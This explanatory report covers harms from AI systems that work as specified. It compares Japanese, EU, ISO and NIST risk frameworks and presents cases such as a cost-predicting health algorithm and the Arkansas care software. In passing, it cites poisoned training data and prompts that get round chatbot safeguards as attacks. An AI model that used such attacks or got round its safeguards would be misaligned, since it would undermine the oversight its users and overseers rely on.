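# Societal and ethical harms from AI systems that work as specified, and how to assess them

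## What it means for AI to cause harm without malfunctioning

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do exactly what its makers required and still leave people worse off, or treat them in a way they have good reason to object to. Engineers find faults by testing a product against its requirements, so they can miss harms from a product that meets them. Governments and researchers therefore put such harms in a separate class of risk, under names such as "societal", "systemic" or "structural", though they disagree about what belongs in it.

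Suppose a housing association buys a system that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The contract requires its ranking to match, at least nine times in ten, that of an experienced surveyor reading the same messages. The system meets this requirement all winter. But a surveyor who has only the messages will also put a long, precise complaint ahead of "heating not good". By March, tenants who write little English have waited nineteen days for a working boiler, while their neighbours have waited six. Nobody attacked the system, no part of it broke, and the association's quarterly figures record that it met its target.

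### The basic terms

Some of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which the drafters of international safety standards follow, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the housing case, the hazard is the link between a tenant's written English and their place in the queue. The guide limits *harm* to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. That would cover a child who falls ill in a cold flat, but it would not cover the fact, in itself, that the association served some tenants later for a reason unrelated to their need, which may be the part of the complaint the tenants press hardest. Assessing AI requires a wider definition of harm as damage to people's rights and interests, or to the institutions and conditions they share.

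An *ethical value* is something people think is worth protecting for moral reasons, such as privacy, autonomy, dignity or fairness. A *specification* is the set of stated requirements for a system, and many ethical values are never included in one. A *technical failure* occurs when a system does not do what its specification requires, through error, malfunction or breakdown. A system that meets its stated requirements *works as specified*. If the housing contract had also capped the gap in waiting times between language groups, the same ranking would have been a technical failure. Whoever writes a specification decides in advance what will count as a fault, so knowing that a system works as specified is only as reassuring as the specification itself.

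The *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own activities. Here the provider is the software firm and the deployer is the housing association. These terms come from the European Union's AI Act and do not exactly match those used elsewhere. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, defines three business roles. An "AI developer" builds and tunes models, an "AI provider" builds them into products or services, and an "AI business user" uses the result at work. The business user is roughly the European deployer, while a single European provider may be both an AI developer and an AI provider in the Japanese sense.

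An *affected person* is anyone whose interests the system affects, including people who never use it, such as a baby in one of the cold flats. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its partner ministry include some of these people in their term "non-business users", which covers those who benefit from AI without using it directly and who sometimes suffer damage. In the guidelines' full appendix, the ministries also count third parties who fit none of these roles as stakeholders.

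### Japan's line between technical and societal risk

Japan's guidelines are voluntary. The ministries first issued them in April 2024 and added a classification of risks a year later in version 1.1, according to their note on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025). They still label the classification tentative. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026.

The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) first divides risks into technical and societal. It defines technical risks as those "primarily associated with AI systems" and societal risks as "existing risks that may also arise in AI or be amplified by AI". The Japanese original, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), draws the contrast more sharply, defining technical risks as those mainly *specific* to AI systems. The ministries are separating risks peculiar to AI from risks that predate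 it. They then divide technical risks by the stage at which they arise, and societal risks by the area of life they affect.

| Category | Heading | Risks under it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Training and input | Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data |
| Technical | Output | Biased or inconsistent outputs; false outputs, such as hallucinations |
| Technical | Post-response | Black-box decisions and inadequate explanations |
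| Societal | Ethics and law | Inappropriate handling of personal information; accidents that endanger life; discriminatory outputs; excessive dependence; misuse |
| Societal | Economic activity | Infringement of intellectual property; financial loss; leaks of confidential information; unemployment; concentration of data and profits; infringement of professional qualifications |
| Societal | Information space | Disinformation and misinformation; damage to democracy; filter bubbles and echo chambers; loss of diversity and inclusion; reproduction of biases |
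| Societal | Environment | Energy use and environmental load |

The appendix briefly describes each risk, often with a real incident. Under ethics and law, the ministries cite a Japanese recruitment service that predicted which applicants would drop out or turn down an offer. The company had explained this poorly to the students concerned, and for a time its terms did not properly cover sharing the information with third parties. It closed the service after criticism. The ministries object to the opaque use of personal information and report no error in the predictions. The entry on excessive dependence covers employers who accept an AI system's assessment of a candidate without checking it, and students who hand in generated essays instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves.

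The economic category includes the complaints of artists who sued because image generators produced pictures resembling their work, the lack of high-performance AI for countries whose languages have few speakers, and the worry that people will lose their jobs to AI. Less obviously, it includes chatbots that answer legal or medical questions, because they may be doing work that the law reserves for qualified people, even if the answers are good.

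One of the ministries' examples for the information space is an election campaign abroad that used a personality quiz on a social network to sort voters by temperament and target advertising at them. Another is convergence. Opinions may become more alike if a whole society puts its questions to the same model in the same way, and markets may become less stable if financial firms share the same algorithms for judging risk, even if each firm's software performs well. The only entry under the environmental heading is the electricity that data centres use, and the ministries add that AI can also help to manage energy more efficiently.

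The table now lists biased outputs on its technical side and discriminatory outputs under ethics and law. In version 1.1, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also published in English, the two shared one entry on the technical side. The example was a company whose recruitment tool marked women down, reportedly because almost all the résumés in its ten years of training data came from men. The ministries have moved that example along with the term "discriminatory outputs". In a note on the 2026 changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容*, they explain that deciding whether an output discriminates takes a legal and ethical judgement, because technical characteristics alone cannot settle it. *Oh-Ebashi Newsletter* (2026), published by a law firm, highlights the change in its summary of the update for companies.

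Only bias in the statistical sense remains on the technical side. The new example is a shop whose training data over-represents customers with one taste, so it recommends the wrong goods to everyone else. Those customers may be annoyed, but they aren't entitled to better recommendations in the way that a job applicant is entitled to equal treatment.

The distinction is sound, and the recruitment tool shows that it depends on what sort of judgement a case calls for. The ministries changed their view of that judgement between the two versions of the guidelines, though the tool stayed the same. They changed their advice less than their table. For discriminatory outputs, as for biased ones, the fairness measures they list concern bias in data, in algorithms and in the inputs or prompts that users supply. Those measures would not have helped the housing association much, because ranking people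 by their messages is itself unfair, even if the ranking agrees perfectly with the surveyor's.

### Where the third category came from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into three classes, whereas Japan uses two. Misuse, which the report calls "malicious use", covers deliberate use of AI for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control over them. Systemic risks come from deployment across a society, and the 2026 edition discusses two: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

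This scheme classifies risks differently from the Japanese one. If a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom, the Japanese scheme counts it as a societal risk, under ethics and law, while Bengio's group counts it as misuse. The two schemes also differ on bias. The report's first full edition, published in January 2025, treated bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. Japan's ministries treated discriminatory outputs in much the same way until this year.

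In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI dangers into accidents and misuse leaves something out. Most discussion at the time used these two categories: accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, either the person who misbehaved or the engineer who could have built the system better, and that policy then targets that person. They proposed a third, *structural* view, which covers how a technology changes the situation people act in and how that situation shapes the technology in turn.

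In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although its sensors had detected the pedestrian. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking, by one account because an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors'. A better detector would not have removed that competitive pressure. AI could also contribute to harm when every system involved works perfectly. If it made an enemy's nuclear launchers easier to find, governments might doubt that their own would survive a first strike, and they would have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

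Zwetsloot and Dafoe were worried mainly about war and about races between rival states or firms, and the third category still implies harm on something like that scale. The housing association's case therefore fits awkwardly into these categories. Nobody misused its ranking system, and calling the result a malfunction would mean rejecting the contract's definition of correct performance. One landlord's repair queue is also hardly systemic in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only general-purpose AI and so would exclude a tool built to sort repair requests. The harm can be explained structurally, since the association answers for meeting a target that doesn't cover who waits, but it is far smaller than the harms that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Later schemes divide the causes of harm more finely. One of them uses six mechanisms that the Center for Security and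 Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, drew from recorded incidents.

### Two ambiguities

"Societal" can describe the kind of cause a harm has or the scale of its effect, and most documents on the subject switch between the two meanings. Japan's table, for example, counts both the ransom call and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon as societal harms. The call harmed one family, while the picture, which the appendix lists under disinformation, briefly lowered an American share index by more than a hundred dollars.

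How people interpret "societal" determines who acts. The ministries tell companies that some of the listed risks need a response from government and society as a whole, and that no business has to tackle all of them at once. That is sensible advice about election interference or the energy use of an entire industry. But a manager who takes "societal" to mean "very large" could also use it to excuse inaction on discriminatory outputs and excessive dependence, when the company that chose and configured the system is often the only party able to address them. Someone who instead looks only at how a single product affects each person will miss harms that appear when a hundred firms install the same one.

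The second ambiguity is whether the system worked. Under Japan's definition, a societal risk is one that existed before AI and that AI may raise or amplify. Such a risk can come about through a fault as easily as without one, so the distinction between "technical" and "societal" does not depend on whether something broke. The ministries' societal risks include, under accidents, a self-driving car that crashes because its AI malfunctions. The ministries also moved the recruitment tool's treatment of women to the societal side, but they still attribute it to a defect in machine learning.

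A technical risk can also arise when a system works as specified. The ministries count the black box as a technical risk, and their example is a credit card whose holders reported lower limits for women than for men on the same income. When the financial regulator asked for proof that the algorithm was sound, the company could not explain how it worked. The algorithm may have been meeting every requirement the company had set for it.

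*Societal risk* therefore needs to be defined as the chance that deploying or using an AI system damages people's rights and interests, or shared institutions and conditions, whether or not the system malfunctions. The headings in Japan's table do not show whether a system met its specification, so an assessor who starts from the table has to check that separately. For the recruitment tool, the next step depends on the answer. Engineers can try to correct a fault in the training data. The company did try, then abandoned the tool because a corrected version might discriminate in some other way.

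## How to tell a technical failure from a harm of a working system

The recruitment tool that marked women down failed if its makers required it to find the best candidates, but if they required it to find people who resembled past recruits, it worked and the requirement caused the harm. An assessor therefore has to find out what the specification was before asking whether the system met it.

### A test in four steps

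1. Write down the requirements that a tester could check. Beside them, write what the buyer wanted the system for, because the two often differ.
2. Find out whether the system meets those requirements in actual use. The vendor's word is not enough.
3. Suppose that it met them perfectly, every time. Would the harm remain?
4. If any of it would, look for the cause in the purpose, the target, the people left out or the setting.

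Harm that disappears at step three comes from technical failure. Harm that remains comes from a working system, and a further question for each possible cause helps to locate it:

- Purpose: would people have good reason to object even if the system achieved its aim in full? If a shopping site secretly ranks its own brands above better ones, a more exact ranking only makes things worse.
- Target: does the system pursue a measurable stand-in for what the buyer wanted, and do the two come apart?
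- People left out: would one more requirement, written on behalf of people whom the specification ignores, remove the harm?
- Setting: would the same system be harmless somewhere else?

Even if the ranking in the housing case agreed with the surveyor every time, tenants who write little English would wait longer for a boiler. The target is wrong, because a surveyor's reading of a message is a poor guide to how badly a home needs repair. The contract also leaves those tenants out. Because one harm can have several causes, it is worth looking for others after finding the first.

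### What safety engineers already do

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification was right for the job. The housing association verified its ranking every quarter but never validated it.

Car makers have faced the same gap. The ISO 26262 family of standards covers hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. That assumption is weak for a car that brakes or steers using cameras and software. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", therefore covers hazards in vehicles without such faults (ISO, 2022). Some of these hazards come from technical limits, such as a sensor's range, and others from an "insufficiency of specification". For example, if engineers specify a cruise control's following distance incompletely, the car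 may drive too close to the one in front even though nothing in it has broken. ISO has since marked the 2022 edition for revision.

ISO uses "validation" more narrowly, to mean showing through examination and tests that a vehicle will meet agreed criteria for acceptable risk. Somebody still has to choose those criteria, and the standard defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Even the approval of braking software therefore depends partly on a moral judgement.

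System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a more general method for finding hazards. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that it accounts for accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even if no component has failed. Her collaborator Thomas (2020) sets out four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts state the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. Next they identify unsafe control actions, and finally they work out how those actions could occur, including through flawed assumptions and missing requirements.

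A later set of slides by Thomas (2024), also called *STPA Introduction*, applies this to a spacecraft. The loss is a crash, and the unsafe action is switching off the thrusters in mid-air. This can happen if the computer registers the vibration of the unfolding legs as touchdown. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of teaching slides, describes a similar accident involving an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. The plane's software blocked the thrust reversers during flight, as designed. When the plane landed and skidded on a film of water, the software did not register the landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

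STPA is easier to adapt to social harms than ISO 21448 because the analysts choose the losses at the start. The housing association could list "a tenant waits longer because of how they write" as a loss. By mapping the feedback, it would then find that whoever sets the target never hears from the tenants who are waiting. But STPA can't guarantee that anyone will think to list that loss.

Software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers make a related mistake by equating safety with a system doing what they intended, whereas safety engineers also look for harm that arises from the intention itself. Khlaaf also warns against borrowing hardware methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part might break. Those methods suit parts that fail at random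 and at known rates, but they are poor at exposing design mistakes. A vendor's long list of component failures is therefore very little help with step three.

### Six mechanisms from recorded incidents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started instead with harm that had already happened. Its researchers annotated more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that relies on press reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on that work to study the "chain of harm" in each case, meaning the events that lead from a system's deployment to the damage. It identifies six recurring patterns, three intentional and three unintentional.

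| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Users do harm with it against the developer's intentions | Hateful voice clones of celebrities |
| Attack | Attackers exploit a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | Wrongful arrests after false face matches |
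| Failure of human oversight | People in charge miss a problem or do not overrule the system | Drivers who stop watching a partly automated car |
| Integration harm | A working system has unintended effects in its setting | Shift scheduling at Starbucks |

Hoffmann checked the scheme on 200 incidents drawn at random, because the first set was not a random sample and the database had grown by more than half since the work began. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism. Those 89 may include systems that met their specifications, because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure whether or not a specification ruled it out. The report's examples of AI failure include COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, but measures of fairness conflict, so a tool can satisfy one while breaching another. Integration harm is probably under-represented, since reporters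 prefer more dramatic stories.

Hoffmann warns that the categories overlap. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the totals for the random sample add up to more than 200. In 48 cases there was too little information to tell harm by design from misuse.

A British visa scandal shows how differently the same case can be classified. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, staff reviewers then declared more than half of the tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, class it as a failure of design, because the system's design favoured catching cheats over protecting the innocent. Both descriptions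 fit, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

Intent is also a matter of degree. Some deployers could not have foreseen the harm they caused, while others ignored an obvious danger. Hoffmann treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, so a company may have been negligent even when its case is labeled an "integration harm".

### The test applied to three cases

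Starbucks used software to match shifts to the number of customers it expected. Hoffmann reports that staff received constantly changing schedules, often at short notice, and that their weekly hours varied dramatically. With perfect forecasts, the company might have been able to publish shifts earlier, which would have removed some of the harm. But hours and wages would still have risen and fallen with the number of customers, because the software was specified to serve the company's interest in low costs, without regard to the workers' need for a predictable income.

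Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, in 2016. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers set off later for emergency calls, took longer to arrive and were less likely to arrest anyone. If every alert had been a real gunshot, the police would have had better reason to attend, but an officer checking an alert still could not have answered another call. The cause is therefore the setting, a police force with a limited number of officers. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Starbucks, because a perfect detector would have sent officers out less often by avoiding false alerts. Hoffmann gives no figure for false alerts, so we don't know how much of the delay would have remained.

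The Arkansas case, by contrast, involved a technical failure. The state used an algorithm to turn answers to a health questionnaire into hours of home care for people with disabilities. Many recipients lost hours drastically although their needs had not changed. A court case revealed that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The harm from those errors counts as a technical failure because it would not have occurred if the software had applied the rules correctly. If other people lost hours under the correct formula, the test must be repeated for them, with the formula as the specification.

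### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

Outsiders can rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, its target and what later happened to the people it scored. Physician and health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors had access to all three at a large American academic hospital. The hospital used an algorithm to help choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. If patients scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors whether the programme would help them.

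Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The paper does not name the product, but PBS identified the seller as the health services company Optum in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year without using race.

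The researchers asked whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcome on average. If R is the score, Y the outcome, and W and B the two groups, calibration requires that

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E stands for the average. Whether this holds depends on what Y is. When Y was cost, it roughly held. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care cost $4,995. When Y was health, it did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3% before rounding.

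The two results are compatible because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Even a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce this difference in spending.

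The team simulated a different selection to estimate how many people the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Under the four-step test, the system met its checkable requirement of predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries had used the same measure to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one. The harm would remain even if the system predicted cost perfectly, because the hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs and cost was the wrong target for that. Cost was still an understandable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer also told *Scientific American*, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major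 Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a patient's needs and is available in many datasets.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

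The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the algorithm was changed to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The replication makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to one hospital. The 84% reduction describes a change in scores, and the new version had not yet reached patients when the paper appeared.

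### The objection that much AI does not work

Raji and colleagues think discussions of AI ethics too often take for granted that the products work. They call this the functionality assumption and argue that it makes vendors look good. For example, a critic who warns that an advertising system can control how people vote is repeating the vendor's own marketing claim. But some products don't work. Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition pilot that had a reported error rate of 100%.

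They examined 283 cases from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and sorted them into four kinds of failure. Some products attempted the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down under real conditions after release, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. They selected these cases because the technology had failed, so we can't tell from the total how much AI harm comes from failure. Hoffmann's random sample is better evidence of that, and it partly supports them, since failure was the most common mechanism.

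The paper dates from 2022 and dismisses fears about highly capable AI as premature. That passage is weaker now because general-purpose models have improved greatly, but better models do little to fix a benefits calculator built on bad records. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a forerunner of the Bengio group's later reports, reprints the paper's classification under malfunctions. It adds that some of these problems appear only in real use, so testing a model beforehand may miss them.

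Assuming that a product works also distorts assessments. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors of hiring tools mostly check whether the selection rate for protected groups reaches four-fifths of the rate for others, and rarely check whether the tool can pick good employees. A tool that rejects applicants arbitrarily can therefore pass an audit if it does so at similar rates across groups.

This is a good reason to put step two before step three. Whether a product does what its seller claims is usually easier to measure than whether its effects are just, and a product that does nothing useful has no benefits to set against its harms. The law is also clearer. In the United States, a buyer or regulator can use rules on deceptive practices, warranties and defective products without first settling what fairness requires. But the assessment can't stop when a product passes step two, because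 the health algorithm would have passed any test of how well it predicted cost.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as working. Raji and colleagues concede that functionality is hard to define, and that a vendor may choose specifications that do not solve the buyer's problem. Their examples of dysfunction include a hospital allocation algorithm whose misjudgements mostly affect Black and poorer patients, a description that fits the one Obermeyer studied. That algorithm met its technical target but failed to achieve the hospital's aim. An assessor who recorded both the aim and the target at step one can report both results, and can ask whether the seller told the hospital which of the two the algorithm was designed to meet.

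Some products do not work and would still cause harm if they did. Raji and colleagues describe many predictive policing tools as practically impossible, because nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes occur. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, write that even a more accurate model would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal justice system.

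### What a wrong classification costs

Treating a harm of purpose as an error leads an organisation to spend its money on accuracy. A police force might answer complaints about predictive policing by collecting more data and buying a better model, which would mean more surveillance for residents who object to being watched so closely. Kusner and Loftus warn that these tools can also hide problems in policing itself, such as officers who have no stake in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

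Making the same mistake with the health algorithm would have improved its cost forecasts but left sick Black patients below the programme's cutoff. Relying on doctors to correct the scores would not have helped much. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and that choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. The developers could fix the problem by changing what the algorithm predicted and keeping the rest of their method.

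The opposite mistake is to treat an error as a disagreement about values. Arkansas could have consulted at length on how to share out home care fairly while its software kept miscalculating hours for people with cerebral palsy. Recipients complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until the lawsuit. Idaho used an algorithm to set limits on disability assistance, and derived its formula after discarding two-thirds of the state's records as faulty or nonsensical. People whose allowances fell could appeal, but the officials who heard the appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

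## Which assessment framework to use and what each asks about society

Arkansas and Idaho might have caught their mistakes earlier if a rule had required someone to write down, before the software went into use, who could lose care and who could overrule a score. An organisation can record this in an *impact assessment*, a documented study of what a system may do to individuals, groups and society, which it completes before deployment and updates afterwards. A framework sets out what the assessor studies and in what order.

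Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legally binding framework. Three others are voluntary: the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Large AI companies also have their own procedures. An assessor choosing among them needs to know who must use each one, whose harm it covers, when the assessment takes place and how it connects societal risks with technical ones.

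### Who has to assess

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, or FRIA. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess nearly all of these systems. The exception, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, is software used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Any deployer must assess systems that score people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance.

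Under these limits, Article 27 probably does not cover the housing association's system. The association may be the right kind of deployer, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists housing among the public services that private bodies may provide. But the high-risk list covers decisions about who is eligible for public assistance, and the association's system only puts repair requests in order. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants uses a high-risk system but provides no public service, so Article 27 would not have covered the recruitment tool that marked women down, even in Europe. The provider of such a tool has to manage its risks under a different article.

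The duty begins on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed it from 2 August 2026. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including the FRIA |
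| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date in the table is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this exemption. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 may therefore never have to assess it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil society groups, warns that the exemption gives providers a reason to rush products out before the deadline.

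Some governments outside the EU also require assessments of their own departments. Canadian federal bodies must complete an online Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate a decision about people (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*). The assessment scores each project from level I to level IV, and the duties increase with the level. In the United States, guidance requires federal agencies to manage the risks of certain uses of AI that affect rights or safety. The Biden administration issued this guidance and the Trump administration reissued it in 2025, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

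### The six elements of Article 27

Suppose a European public agency had bought the Arkansas home-care algorithm. Its assessment would have to contain:

- (a) a description of the process in which the agency will use the system, such as how questionnaire answers become hours of care and what staff do with the result
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom that use is likely to affect, such as recipients with cerebral palsy, and perhaps the relatives who step in when hours fall
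- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- (e) how staff will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions
- (f) what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints

Element (d) covers both technical and societal risks. The provider tests the product and describes its limits, and the deployer adds what it knows about the people it serves. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act*, 2026), the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac says the Act is part of the EU's product safety law but also makes protecting fundamental rights a primary objective. The division of labour in element (d) reflects both purposes, but it depends heavily on the provider's information. The Arkansas vendor, for example, could not have disclosed its software's miscalculations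 because it had not noticed them.

Element (f) might have helped more. An official with a duty to investigate complaints could have found the Arkansas errors before the lawsuit, and Idaho would have had to explain what its appeals could achieve.

The six elements do not require a deployer to consider whether it should use the system at all, weigh benefits against harms, or consult anyone. These omissions matter when a system causes harm while working as specified. The elements also cover only harm to people and groups. If fifty agencies buy the same formula and public trust in home care declines, the decline belongs in an assessment only if a deployer can describe it as harm to some group.

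The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must update the assessment when, in its own judgment, an element has changed. It must also notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, using an official template.

The European Commission published a draft of that template on 16 November 2026, which its AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the six elements, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A draft notice explains who must assess and when. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to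 use the final version once the Commission adopts it, so an organisation that designs its own form now will probably have to copy its answers into the official template later.

### The dispute over data protection assessments

Many deployers already have to write a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which EU law requires when an organisation handles personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Article 27 originally said that a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the article's obligations. Under the Omnibus, where a DPIA already meets an obligation, the deployer may refer to the relevant part or copy it into the FRIA, and the AI Office's template must leave room for both.

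EDRi welcomes the survival of the FRIA, which industry had pressed legislators to remove or replace, but fears that deployers will claim to have answered every question without carrying out a real assessment. A DPIA deals with risks from processing personal data, but a system can also damage rights through its design, through automation itself, or through data that doesn't identify anyone. EDRi concedes that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but says that in practice the vast majority of organisations focus on data security.

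The wording only partly supports EDRi. A deployer may cross-refer to its DPIA only for obligations that the DPIA already meets, and only "when conducting" a FRIA, so it still has to conduct one. EDRi accepts that reuse is harmless where the two documents cover the same issue. Problems will arise when busy compliance staff decide too quickly that they do. A DPIA of the housing association's repair queue would establish whether the association may keep tenants' messages, for how long, and who can read them. The association could answer all of these questions correctly without noticing that tenants who write little English wait thirteen days longer for a boiler.

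Joint forms can encourage the same mistake through the order of their questions. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, lets the user describe a project once for both assessments. The description covers the personal data first, then the operations performed on it, and then the AI system. An assessor using a form like this would do well to list the affected people on a separate sheet first.

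### Whose harm counts as a risk

The ISO standards separate what could go wrong for an organisation from what could go wrong for other people, two questions that managers often merge. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. Under that definition, a cold flat matters to the housing association if it threatens a target, the budget or its reputation.

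ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications can affect individuals and societies. It is meant for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. The first half covers the assessment process, including when to assess, who is responsible, where to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, who approves the result, and how to monitor and review it. The second half covers what to document, from the system's purpose and data to the people it affects and the measures to take.

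The standard's contents list has a clause on benefits and harms, which covers harm from a working system, and a later clause on system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The first takes up about three of the standard's 39 pages, and the second takes up less than one. An assessor who follows the standard in order therefore looks at ordinary use before breakdowns. The standard also has a heading for "geographical area and languages", which could have prompted the housing association to find out which languages its tenants write in.

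ISO/IEC 42001 connects the two kinds of assessment. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system (its policies, roles and objectives for AI), and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must have a process for assessing consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and must consider the results when it assesses its own risks. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out that process and has an annex on its use with each of the other two standards. Customers can therefore make an impact assessment compulsory in practice by insisting on a 42001 certificate. But the certificate covers only the management system, so a certified organisation can still deploy a product that treats people unfairly.

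NIST's framework, published in January 2023, starts from a broader definition of risk. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and "ecosystems" includes the financial system and the natural environment. Harm to people includes damage to a person's civil liberties, discrimination against a group, and harm to a society's democratic participation. The framework has four functions, *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage* (Irigoyen and colleagues).

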